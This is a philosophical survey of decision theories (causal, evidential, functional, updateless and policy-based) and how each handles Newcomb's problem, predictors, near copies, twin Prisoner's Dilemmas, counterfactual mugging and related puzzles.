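Schwarz seems to be right about impossibility. There are many possible worlds in which the agent takes one box. In some she runs a different function, and in others her hand slips. A causal agent can suppose any of these. She would be supposing something impossible only if she also supposed that she was running the same function on the same inputs without a malfunction, which CDT does not require. Determinism does not change this. It implies that the past or the laws of nature would have had to be different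 for her to act otherwise, but that is mathematically possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they object that causal agents base their choices on situations they are sure will not arise. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a version of an old story, adapted from an example of Arif Ahmed's. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo at no cost, and if she and Death end up in different cities she survives, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death has already chosen his city, and he predicts everything perfectly except the result of a truly random coin, which someone offers her for $1. Letting the coin decide where she goes would raise her chance of surviving from zero to 50 per cent.

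A causal agent turns the coin down. Let p be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. She values staying at (1 − p) × $1,000 and leaving at p × $1,000, so at least one of these is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $499, which is half of $1,000 minus its $1 price. She knows that if she doesn't buy the coin, Death will be wherever she goes, but in her calculation she holds his location fixed while varying her own. A functional agent supposes that Death's choice would have changed with hers, so she values both staying and leaving at $0 and buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares direct the example at Joyce's and Frank Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and allow that some other version might recommend buying the coin.

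## Which correlations with copies and predictors count

A causal agent can watch a predictor fill the boxes for a thousand strangers and conclude that he will be right about the next one. But when she compares her own options, she holds his forecast of her choice fixed, however good his record is.

It makes no difference whether the predictor runs his procedure before or after the agent has chosen. Suppose he does both. She will expect the two runs to agree, because the same procedure applied to the same data gives the same result. But neither run is an effect of her act, so when she imagines acting differently, she imagines both runs unchanged.

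### An offer that loses money

Newcomb's problem is a poor example of how an agent can lose money by ignoring correlations that her choice doesn't cause, because even a two-boxer gains $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal agent hands over money she could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. She has no randomising device whose result he cannot foresee.

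Whichever box she buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that he foresaw it and left that box empty. Her expected return is:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent sees this and buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the same of other theories that recommend one-boxing, including FDT.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the causal agent's credences that he predicted she would buy the first box and the second box, respectively. Each box holds money unless he predicted she would buy it, so she expects to gain (1 − p₁) × $3 − $1 from buying the first and (1 − p₂) × $3 − $1 from buying the second. The credences add up to at most 1, so at least one is no higher than a half, and she expects to gain at least $0.50 from buying the corresponding box. For example, if p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.3, she expects to gain $0.20 from the first box and $1.10 from the second, so she buys the second. After paying, she takes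 her own choice into account and concludes that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he lets her pay $0.20 to cancel the offer, and she cannot commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she thinks about her Tuesday choice as she would about anyone else's. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. That is a certain loss, and she could have avoided it by refusing both offers. An evidential agent who knew that she would reason causally on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the Tuesday choice seems to be at fault.

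A causal agent can therefore believe in a predictor of her own actions. She holds this belief on Monday, and again on Tuesday once she has paid, and leaves it out of her reasoning only while she compares acts.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a general method for exploiting a causal decision theorist when her causal expectation of some outcome differs from her evidential one. The bookmaker attaches a bet on that outcome to the act, and she prices it using her causal expectation. Immediately after she acts, before she learns anything else, the bookmaker offers her another bet on the same outcome. She prices this one by conditioning on her act, and the bookmaker profits from the difference. The method fails if she is already certain how she will act, because the two expectations then coincide. In the seller's game she can't settle into that certainty, because the surer she is of buying one box, the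 better the other looks.

If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict, she would find money at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) suspects that causal reasoning itself would make her unpredictable. He studies another unstable problem, in which a causal agent keeps changing her mind until time runs out, and argues that this amounts to tossing a mental coin. If so, forbidding randomisation would mean forbidding CDT. He suggests that the argument might extend to the seller's game but does not show that it does.

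Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who is right only 60 per cent of the time can still profit by putting between $2 and $2.50 in each box instead of $3. They cite an online program that had played people at rock-paper-scissors for about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A causal agent also never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box she values most, so she will not toss one if the seller empties both boxes whenever he sees her do so. Neal's defence might protect a human buyer whose thoughts keep shifting, but it would not protect a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read.

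Declining is awkward too. An agent who buys nothing thinks it 75 per cent likely that the seller foresaw this, in which case both boxes hold $3, and a causal theorist will ask why she doesn't buy one. She has to answer that if she were the sort of agent who did, the money would probably not be there. That answer relies on a link between her choice and the forecast, so she also needs an account of which such links should count.

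### Simulators, genes and nationalities

A predictor might run a detailed simulation of the agent, test her for a gene that accompanies two-boxing 99.9 per cent of the time, or look at her passport, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. All three methods could have excellent track records, and an evidential agent who knows nothing else relevant to the prediction will take one box in each case.

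FDT is meant to distinguish a predictor who simulates the agent from one who reads her genes or passport. A simulation runs her decision function, but her genes and birthplace do not depend on that function, just as eye colour did not in Levinstein and Soares's example. So she should take one box when the predictor simulates her, and both boxes when he reads genes or passports. The passport predictor expects a Scot to take one box, so a Scot who understands his method can take both and leave with $1,001,000. If an English agent could fool him by faking a Scottish accent, he would be basing his predictions on accents rather than passports.

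It is harder to classify near copies, such as a sibling who thinks much as the agent does, or one release of a language model facing the next. Like a simulation, a near copy runs a decision process, but that process is not quite the same as the agent's.

William MacAskill argues that no fact about the world settles whether two such systems run the same algorithm. In a passage quoted by Bentham's Bulldog (2026) in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, he imagines a foreign calculator identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't and omits it when the ordinary one does. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign marks a positive number in that country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill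 concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they share an algorithm depends on how someone interprets their displays.

A looser standard of sameness also causes problems. If any process with the right pattern of inputs and outputs counts as running the agent's algorithm, then some part of the US economy might qualify. When the agent supposed that her algorithm gave a different output, she would then have to suppose a different economy too, and let that difference affect whether she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

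MacAskill also doubts that there is a sensible place to draw the line. In a series of predictors ranging from one who mechanically follows a crude cue to one who models the agent in full, there is a point where the predictor stops merely passing on a cue and starts to run the right sort of algorithm. FDT's advice switches there from taking both boxes to taking one, although the neighbouring predictors hardly differ.

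### Correlation or something else

The obvious repair is to replace talk of sameness with ordinary credences. The agent compares what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box" with what she would expect if she learned that it returns "both". This also avoids counterpossibles, since she is only imagining a discovery about herself. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this repair turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would be evidence that she lacks the two-boxing gene, so she would take one box when the predictor reads her genes. She would give up smoking in the lesion problem for the same reason.

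If an agent in the smoking lesion problem counts only the evidence her output gives about other algorithms, she can ignore the lesion, since it is not an algorithm. But the case is easy to adjust so that an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is then evidence about another algorithm, and the theory still recommends abstaining.

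FDT therefore seems to need a measure of how similar two algorithms are that depends neither on how well their decisions correlate nor on irrelevant likenesses, such as whether two people make similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog sees no candidate for such a measure and doubts that there could be one. He can make sense of having some credence that his near-twin will cooperate given that he himself cooperates, but not of a further, non-statistical fact about how far their algorithms are linked.

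He adds a puzzle in which he plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to him up to that moment, and who in fact defects. If he also defects, they appear to run the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. But if he cooperates, their algorithms differ, which is a reason to defect. The players' ignorance of each other's choices does not resolve the puzzle, because he is asking which act there is most objective reason to do.

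These arguments don't affect exact copies or faithful simulations, since everyone agrees that the same process runs twice in those cases. They do cast doubt on almost every other case, including any predictor with a good but simplified model of the agent. A defender can accept the evidential version and what it implies about smoking, or find a criterion that counts simulations but excludes genes.

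### Pragmatic FDT

A reply from 2026, under the name pragmatic FDT, tries the second course. It does not define when two algorithms are the same. It asks whether the agent can find a mapping between her decision process and some other process, check that it holds, and gain by acting on it. If f is her process and g is the other, a mapping φ relabels the inputs and outputs of one as those of the other, so that for every input x in the range that matters:

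g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

She then decides in four steps:

1. She works out the act CDT recommends and its expected utility, which serves as a baseline.
2. She searches for mappings that are likely to hold between her own process and parts of the world.
3. For each mapping, she finds the best policy on the assumption that by choosing it she also sets what the other process does. She weights that payoff by her probability that the mapping holds, and uses the remaining probability for the case where the world ignores her choice and behaves as CDT assumes.
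4. She adopts the best such policy if it beats the baseline. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and thinks with probability q that the predictor has run a faithful simulation of her. Apart from that, she expects him to have foreseen two-boxing, and gives box B only a 0.01 chance of being full. Her baseline is $11,000 for taking both boxes. If she takes one, she expects:

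q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $10,000

This is more than $11,000 once q exceeds about 0.001, so she switches if the chance that the mapping is real is more than roughly one in a thousand.

The threshold depends on her starting causal credence that box B is full. If it were 0.99, the baseline would be $991,000, and she would switch only if q were above 0.1. This is odd because the baseline credits two-boxing with a million dollars that a simulator would have withheld. The procedure would be better if she scored both acts under the same mapping. One-boxing would then be worth q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing whatever her starting credence, so the threshold would always be 0.001.

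In the gene case, the only candidate is a mapping from her decision to her gene. To confirm it, someone would have to see the gene change when the decision changed, and nobody has. Without a usable mapping, she falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. But the threshold is low, so if she thinks there is even a 0.2 per cent chance that the gene-reader also simulates people, one-boxing wins from the $11,000 baseline.

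A great deal therefore depends on checking whether another process matches the agent's own. An exact copy needs almost no checking, and neither does the same code on another machine, barring hardware faults. Two different sorting programs can return the same output for every input even though they work differently inside. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a very low offer, which is enough if that is the decision at hand. When the agent can't see inside a process, she can give it varied inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. Randomised trials can test what lies behind a predictor's record. An experimenter could persuade a random half of a group to become one-boxers before the predictor examines them. Its forecasts would reflect the change of mind if it simulates people, but not if it reads their genes.

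This gives an answer to each of MacAskill's worries. The two calculators match under a mapping that flips the sign, and the agent need not ask what the foreign maker intended. Nobody has proposed a mapping between one person's brain and the US economy that the person could use. The verdict does jump as predictors improve, sometimes more than once, at the points where a mapping the agent can use appears or changes. She takes both boxes when facing the passport-reader, and usually when facing a shrewd human judge, who relies on gut feeling and so can't reward a subtler policy. She takes one box when facing a simulator. If she becomes able to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box there and both in reality.

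A correlation between an agent's decision and another process counts if that process would follow a change in her way of deciding. An algorithm that checks for a lesion fails this test. It responds to the lesion and would give the same result if her way of deciding were altered, so no mapping connects the two. The test is stricter than requiring correlation alone, and experiments can sometimes settle whether a process passes it.

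Relabelling alone does very little to settle which correlations count, because on a single occasion with two possible outcomes, one can map almost any process onto any other. The mapping therefore has to hold over a range of inputs, and the agent has to decide how wide that range must be. Pragmatic FDT also stipulates that choosing a policy sets the mapped process. This stipulation is a rule for what to suppose, whereas FDT was meant to give an account of what would be true if a function returned something else. The rule can go wrong, for example with a predictor who pays agents for choosing their second-best option. And when a near copy agrees with the agent nine times in ten, it is unclear whether the agent has found a mapping that holds with probability 0.9 or only a strong correlation.

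### From the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem by steps

Neal approaches the same boundary from the causal side by asking how a predictor could work with present-day means. His answer is close to the passport-reader. Suppose 80 per cent of people belong to a group where 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group where 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a random 14 per cent of the larger one, he will be right about 77 per cent of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, far above the 50.05 per cent at which CDT and EDT begin to disagree. The participants must not know too much about their own group, or they would learn nothing new about the forecast from their choice.

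Neal argues for taking both boxes through a series of cases. The first is the smoking lesion, which acts by making people want to smoke, so even an evidential agent may smoke once she notices the desire.

Neal next supposes that everyone wants to smoke and knows the link with cancer is not causal. The lesion now causes smoking by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. Because everyone wants to smoke, the desire doesn't reveal who has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Ahmed and Eells reject such cases. Eells argues that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal answers that people who are trying to be rational can still make mistakes, as decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem show. He also supposes that the agent could pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion. EDT would apparently tell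 her to pay and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, and each knows that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of Torontonians take one box, but not which. Box B holds the million if one-boxers are the majority. A participant who initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and who considers herself typical, will be 80 per cent confident of the million if she takes one box and 20 per cent confident if she takes both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet either everyone finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxing fails.

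Neal then returns to individual forecasts with the example of a town of Norwegians and Italians where someone predicts choices with 80 per cent accuracy, perhaps from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know which of these matters or why. Neal thinks that if she knew every causal connection between her choice and the forecast, she should obviously take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the connections are, he concludes that she should also take both without knowing them. Ahmed rejects this kind of inference because her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the details but not afterwards, so she may reasonably choose differently at the two times. Neal's series of cases therefore won't persuade a committed evidentialist. It is a stronger challenge to someone who smokes in the second case but takes one box in the town.

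On Neal's reading, FDT agrees with CDT about both lesion cases, since no other instance of the agent's function affects her health. In the Toronto and town cases, the predictor has no model of her. If FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, its followers will usually leave with $1,000 while one-boxers collect a million, and its proponents can no longer use the argument from riches against CDT. If it recommends one box, she must suppose that the past participants behind the statistics would also have chosen differently if she had, which Neal calls extravagant. FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates her in detail, but Neal argues that CDT also recommends one box in that case, because she cannot tell whether she is the simulation.

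The supposition about past participants is less far-fetched if some of them ran the agent's own function, because their choices then depend on its output just as hers does. In Toronto, this would matter only if enough people shared the function to change which choice had the majority. What FDT recommends when a predictor works from statistics therefore depends on who was in the sample, which a participant would rarely know. If nobody in the sample reasoned as she does, a functional agent should accept two-boxing, and accept that following FDT won't always make her rich.

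### Near copies

Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma may run different functions even if both accept FDT. Real agents can't carry out the ideal calculation, so each approximates it with her own shortcuts and computing power. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) represents this case with a graph in which arrows run from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, and from each approximation to that agent's act. When one agent intervenes on the output of her own approximation, the other agent's approximation and act stay the same. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the other does, so both defect.

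If she conditions on her output instead, it gives her evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other agent will do. Suppose each agent's approximation matches the ideal recommendation 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and she initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If she learns that she cooperates, she is 82 per cent confident that the other agent does too. Her expected payoff is then $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting. The post concludes that UDT and FDT should use conditional probabilities, which is the evidential option that Bentham's Bulldog treats as a defeat. It grants that Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion, is usually thought to favour the causal version.

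The correlation also lasts only while she is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about the other agent's output from her own, so she no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate.

A defender of a causal version of FDT could reply that the two agents might use exactly the same approximation. According to the post, the chance of this is too small to help because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, but that depends on the stakes. With the million-dollar payoffs used so far, a chance above 0.001 would be enough. If mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection 1, and one-sided defection 4 to the defector and 0 to the victim, the chance would have to be above one in three.

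She could also treat both approximations as noisy readings of the ideal theory and ask what would happen if the ideal theory's output were different, much as Yudkowsky and Soares treat a calculator that a cosmic ray might disturb. Both agents would then cooperate. The post questions whether this is principled, since neither agent's choice determines what the ideal theory outputs. The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works like a good psychologist, he may be related to the agent as a near copy is, and the causal version might then take both boxes. If he has modelled her own approximation, his forecast depends on it and she takes one box.

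FDT may not count the correlation between exact copies if they receive different information. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* observes that an FDT agent intervenes only on what FDT recommends to agents with exactly her prior beliefs, causal graph and history of observations. Suppose two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma after one learns that she is player 1 and the other that she is player 2. The first intervenes only on what FDT recommends to player 1, while her copy does what FDT recommends to player 2, so by this rule she has no reason to cooperate. If she could have committed both copies before they learned their roles, she would have chosen a policy of cooperating in either role.

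## Causal theories that choose a policy instead of an act

A causal theorist can recommend taking one box without having to say when two algorithms are the same. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy physically causes both her act and the prediction, so if she intervenes on the policy instead of the act, the prediction changes too.

### Intervening on the policy

Barnett builds a theory on this change and calls it policy-based causal decision theory. The policy node takes values such as "be the kind of agent who takes act a in this problem", and the agent is certain that she will do what her policy prescribes. She chooses the act a that maximises:

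E[U | do(POLICY = "take a in this problem")]

The theory ranks acts, as CDT does, and differs only in how the agent evaluates them. It treats policies that prescribe the same act in the present problem as one policy, even if they prescribe different acts in other problems, so the agent evaluates one policy for each act.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who sets her policy to one-boxing expects $990,000, and one who sets it to two-boxing expects $11,000, so she takes one box. A functional agent gets the same figures, but in the causal version every arrow in the graph stands for a physical influence. The causal agent also supposes nothing impossible, because she could have had a different disposition, and the predictor would then have found different evidence.

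The agent also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because her policy does not cause the lesion. If she conditioned on her policy instead of intervening on it, learning that her policy was to smoke would be evidence that she had the lesion, and she would abstain. Barnett admits that the line between a lesion that shapes a policy and the policy itself looks worryingly arbitrary. An agent who counted the lesion as part of her policy would treat it as something she could set, and would not smoke.

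An experiment could, at least in principle, test the arrows that leave a policy. MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning decision rules to agents, whereas a test of CDT would randomly assign acts. Nobody has a comparable experiment for the arrows that leave a mathematical function.

An obvious objection is that the agent does not choose her policy. Joyce allows that a causal agent may wish she had a one-boxer's options, but denies that she has them. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so an agent who is free to choose her act in Newcomb's problem is free to choose that part of her policy. On his view, by choosing one box she also chooses to have been the kind of agent who takes one box.

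A two-boxer can accept the first half of that reply and reject the second. Her act may settle which policy she had, but the policy causes the act, so she does not bring about the policy by acting. Barnett's formula is best understood as a proposal about what an agent should suppose when she deliberates, not as identifying an effect of her act that other causal theorists had overlooked.

### Being unsure what one has already done

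If agents should follow the best policy, it might seem that they should carry out the second half of a good plan even when they have skipped the first. Barnett tests this with a gym example based on a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A year's membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year she could have preregistered, which would now give her a $100 discount. She cannot remember whether she did, and has credence p that she did.

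Signing up gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 if she did not. Refusing gains her nothing. The best plan was to preregister and then sign, but an agent who is nearly sure that she forgot to preregister should not sign now. CDT gives the sensible answer:

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

She signs if p is above one half. With p at 0.3 she would expect to lose $20, so she refuses.

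Barnett's theory gives the same answer. When the agent sets her policy to "sign", she supposes only that she is the kind of agent who signs in the present problem. Her credence that she preregistered stays at p, so the calculation is the same as before.

A critic could divide the policies more finely, into "preregister and sign" and "sign without having preregistered". The first is the best policy available, so the agent would sign however sure she was that she had forgotten to preregister. Barnett answers that this division is inconsistent with the story, because if the agent is unsure what she did last year, that earlier act is not part of what she is now choosing.

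Newcomb's agent is also unsure about a past event, the prediction, but she lets it vary with her policy because the predictor responded to her policy for the problem she now faces, whereas preregistering was a response to an earlier problem. The verdict also depends on Barnett assigning preregistration the same probability under both policies. If the disposition to sign also made people more likely to have preregistered, the graph would need another arrow and the threshold would change.

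### Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier

Theories related to Barnett's appeared earlier. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, though he had defended two-boxing since the 1970s. Two-boxers usually answer "Why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, a reply Spohn had come to find self-pitying and wrong.

Spohn distinguishes the act from the decision situation, which is the whole set of beliefs and desires that leads to an intention. The decision situation causes the act, and he suggests that it also causes the prediction. An agent who considers everything her decision causes will then decide to take one box. She can also use a simpler graph that leaves out the decision situation, but she must then draw an arrow from her act to the prediction. This arrow reflects the omitted common cause rather than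 backwards causation, which Spohn regards as absurd.

He finds the idea more convincing in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks the toxin. By noon, drinking can only make her ill, so an agent who leaves the decision until then will refuse. If she foresees this tonight, she cannot form the intention.

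If an agent instead decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and what she does at noon. She decides to drink, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon she drinks without further thought. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he acknowledges that this view owes much to the idea of resolute choice, on which an agent can rationally carry out a plan because she has settled on it.

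In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has left, so it is harder to identify a decision she made earlier. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The polar bear belief follows from a person's other beliefs, whereas two-boxers deny that a commitment to one box follows from being rational.

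Where the common cause lies also matters. Ellery Eells placed it further back, in some unknown factor that influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own decision then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn draws a parallel with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

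*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) begins with agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Accepting any single piece doesn't change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she gains by accepting each one, accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take a hundred pieces and stop.

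Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that binding is useful and that standard decision theory is not at fault. Meacham objects that this only tells Eve that she would have done well in some other situation. He offers a rule that avoids the loss without any binding, which is to choose the act one would have bound oneself to at the outset. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, and she looks for the S that maximises:

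Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, u(w) is the utility she initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she acts according to S. The theory is causal if she makes that supposition causally and evidential if she makes it by conditioning.

Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences an agent happened to have. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Barnett, following the philosopher Preston Greene, objects that one-boxers want to reason from an earlier time, which is not the same as reasoning from total ignorance.

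David Gauthier proposed related rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Meacham describes the 1994 version as applying only to an agent who has already made a plan or commitment. If Eve planned to stop at a certain piece, Gauthier's rule requires her to stop there, while cohesive decision theory merely permits it. Meacham's rule needs no plans, foresight or willpower, so it also covers someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem while standing in front of the boxes.

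Barnett locates the policy in the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state also fixes the agent's policy but does not implement it, so the agent may not suppose that the whole history of the universe was different.

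| Account | What the agent varies | Where it lies in time |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | A plan she has adopted | When she adopted it |
| Meacham | A strategy for every problem she could face | At her initial credences, before any evidence |
| Spohn | Her decision, including the beliefs and desires behind it | Before the prediction, even if she discovers it later |
| Barnett | Her policy for the present problem | When something physical first implemented it |

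The timing matters when the prediction is made very early. Meacham imagines a forecast made before the agent is born. She would be too late to influence it by binding herself, so a causal agent would bind herself to take both boxes, and a causal cohesive theory would presumably recommend the same. A program's code, however, can exist long before anyone runs it, and Barnett's policy node is causally upstream of any predictor who has read the code. Barnett would therefore have the program take one box, even if the forecast came before its first run.

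### Ignoring what one has seen

These accounts all change what the agent varies. Whether she should also set aside what she has observed is a separate matter, and the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem cannot decide it, because she observes nothing relevant there. The transparent version can. There the million depends on how she would respond to a full box, and she has four policies to choose from:

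| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

An agent who compares policies and ignores what she sees will choose the policy of taking one box. Neither change to causal decision theory is enough alone. If she compares policies but conditions on seeing the full box, it contains $1 million under every policy, so she takes both boxes, and agents like her average $11,000.

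Suppose instead that she ignores the full box but still intervenes on her act. Her act does not change her credence that box B is full, so she takes both boxes and averages $11,000 again.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore reserve the word "updateless" for theories that choose a policy instead of an act and also don't update on observations. Updateless CDT chooses the policy π that maximises E[U | do(POLICY = π)], which doesn't condition on any observations. They remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who updates acts differently if it chooses policies instead of acts. However, the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is such a case for a causal agent, because choosing a policy is enough to make her take one box, even if she still updates.

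A causal theorist could therefore take one box when box B is opaque and both when she can see the money. Few one-boxers may want to combine these choices, however. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has to be specified carefully, because an agent could resolve to take both boxes if box B is full and only one if it is empty. If the predictor simply forecast how many boxes she would take, he would be wrong whichever number he predicted. Meacham bars such agents from playing. MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor forecast only how she would respond to a full box, so her response to an empty one cannot make the forecast wrong.

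An updateless agent still uses what she learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but finds, on tasting both kinds, that she prefers hummus. Maximising expected utility by her earlier credences would seem to mean choosing avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied in the comments that the best policy by those credences is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. If she was 70 per cent confident that it would be avocado, always choosing avocado would have a 70 per cent chance of giving her the sandwich she prefers, while choosing after tasting would be certain to.

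In the sandwich case, updating and not updating lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when the agent's response to one observation affects either how likely she is to make that observation or what happens to her if she makes a different one. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, her response to seeing a full box affects how likely the box is to be full.

### Counterfactual mugging

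In counterfactual mugging, which Barnett credits to a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov, the agent's response to one result of a coin toss affects her payoff from the other. In Barnett's version, a wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so he explains all this and asks for the $5.

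Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because they condition on tails and paying then costs them $5. An agent who evaluates policies may do either. If she updates, she holds the coin fixed at tails while she varies her policy, and she refuses too. Her policy does cause the psychologist's prediction, but the prediction makes a difference only on heads, and she knows that the coin did not land heads. If she does not update, she treats the coin as though it could still land either way:

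Pay: ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Barnett's formula alone does not determine which calculation to use. Barnett adds the principle that the agent should not condition on anything she observes between the origin of her policy and her act, so she pays. This principle is narrower than Meacham's. If the coin had landed before her policy existed, Barnett's principle would allow her to take the result into account and keep her $5, whereas an agent who reasoned from ur-priors would ignore the result regardless of when the coin was tossed.

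One worry is that a cheat could toss a coin until it landed tails and only then approach her. Barnett replies that this is a different problem, because the cheat would never have given anyone a million. A policy of paying him loses money, so she refuses. But then an updateless agent has to know how her situation came about. If two psychologists told her the same true facts about the latest toss, she should pay only the one who isn't cheating.

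Paying the psychologist in the mugging is harder to defend than leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Agents who follow the policy in Newcomb's problem nearly always get $1 million, whereas every agent who pays in the mugging loses $5, and refusing would not have made tails more likely. Barnett sees no compelling argument for paying in this case, but recommends it because ignoring observations has advantages in other cases.

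Barnett's example comes from Derek Parfit. An agent's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver will take her home if she promises him a large reward on arrival, but she cannot lie convincingly. Once home, a causal or evidential agent would condition on being safe and see no reason to pay. The driver can tell that she would not pay, so he leaves her in the desert. An updateless agent can promise sincerely, because when she decides whether to pay, she will ignore that she is already safe.

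This is a good reason to want to be updateless, but it supports the policy of paying better in the desert than in the mugging. The traveller has already received the benefit she is paying for, while the agent in the mugging has received nothing and hands over $5 for the sake of a result that she knows did not occur.

### Where the copy's policy comes from

Updating makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, because neither player observes anything relevant before choosing. A policy-based agent cooperates only if she draws her causal graph so that her copy's choice is an effect of whatever she sets.

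MacDermott and colleagues describe two programs with identical source code, which compiles separately into a policy for the agent and a policy for her copy. In their physical graph, arrows run from the source code to each policy, and from each policy to that player's act. When the agent intervenes on her own policy, she cuts the arrow to it from the source code, so the copy's policy does not change. Updateless CDT therefore defects, as ordinary CDT does, although updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

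They also draw a logical graph, in which the agent sets how her code compiles everywhere. This graph has an arrow from her policy to her copy's, so she cooperates. They use the same graph for FDT.

Barnett wants the agent to cooperate, but doesn't want to use logical arrows to get that result. On Barnett's reading of the story, the copy has, by stipulation, whatever policy the agent has. Whether the agent's policy therefore causes the copy's act depends on how the two came to be alike, and Barnett gives two possible histories.

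In the first case, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. The writing on the board is the earliest thing that implements the agent's policy. It causes both machines' actions, so the agent sets it and cooperates. In the second case, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the two students, working separately, happen to produce the same algorithm. The instruction does not implement any particular policy, so the agent's policy begins with her own designer's work. That work does not cause her copy's policy, so she defects.

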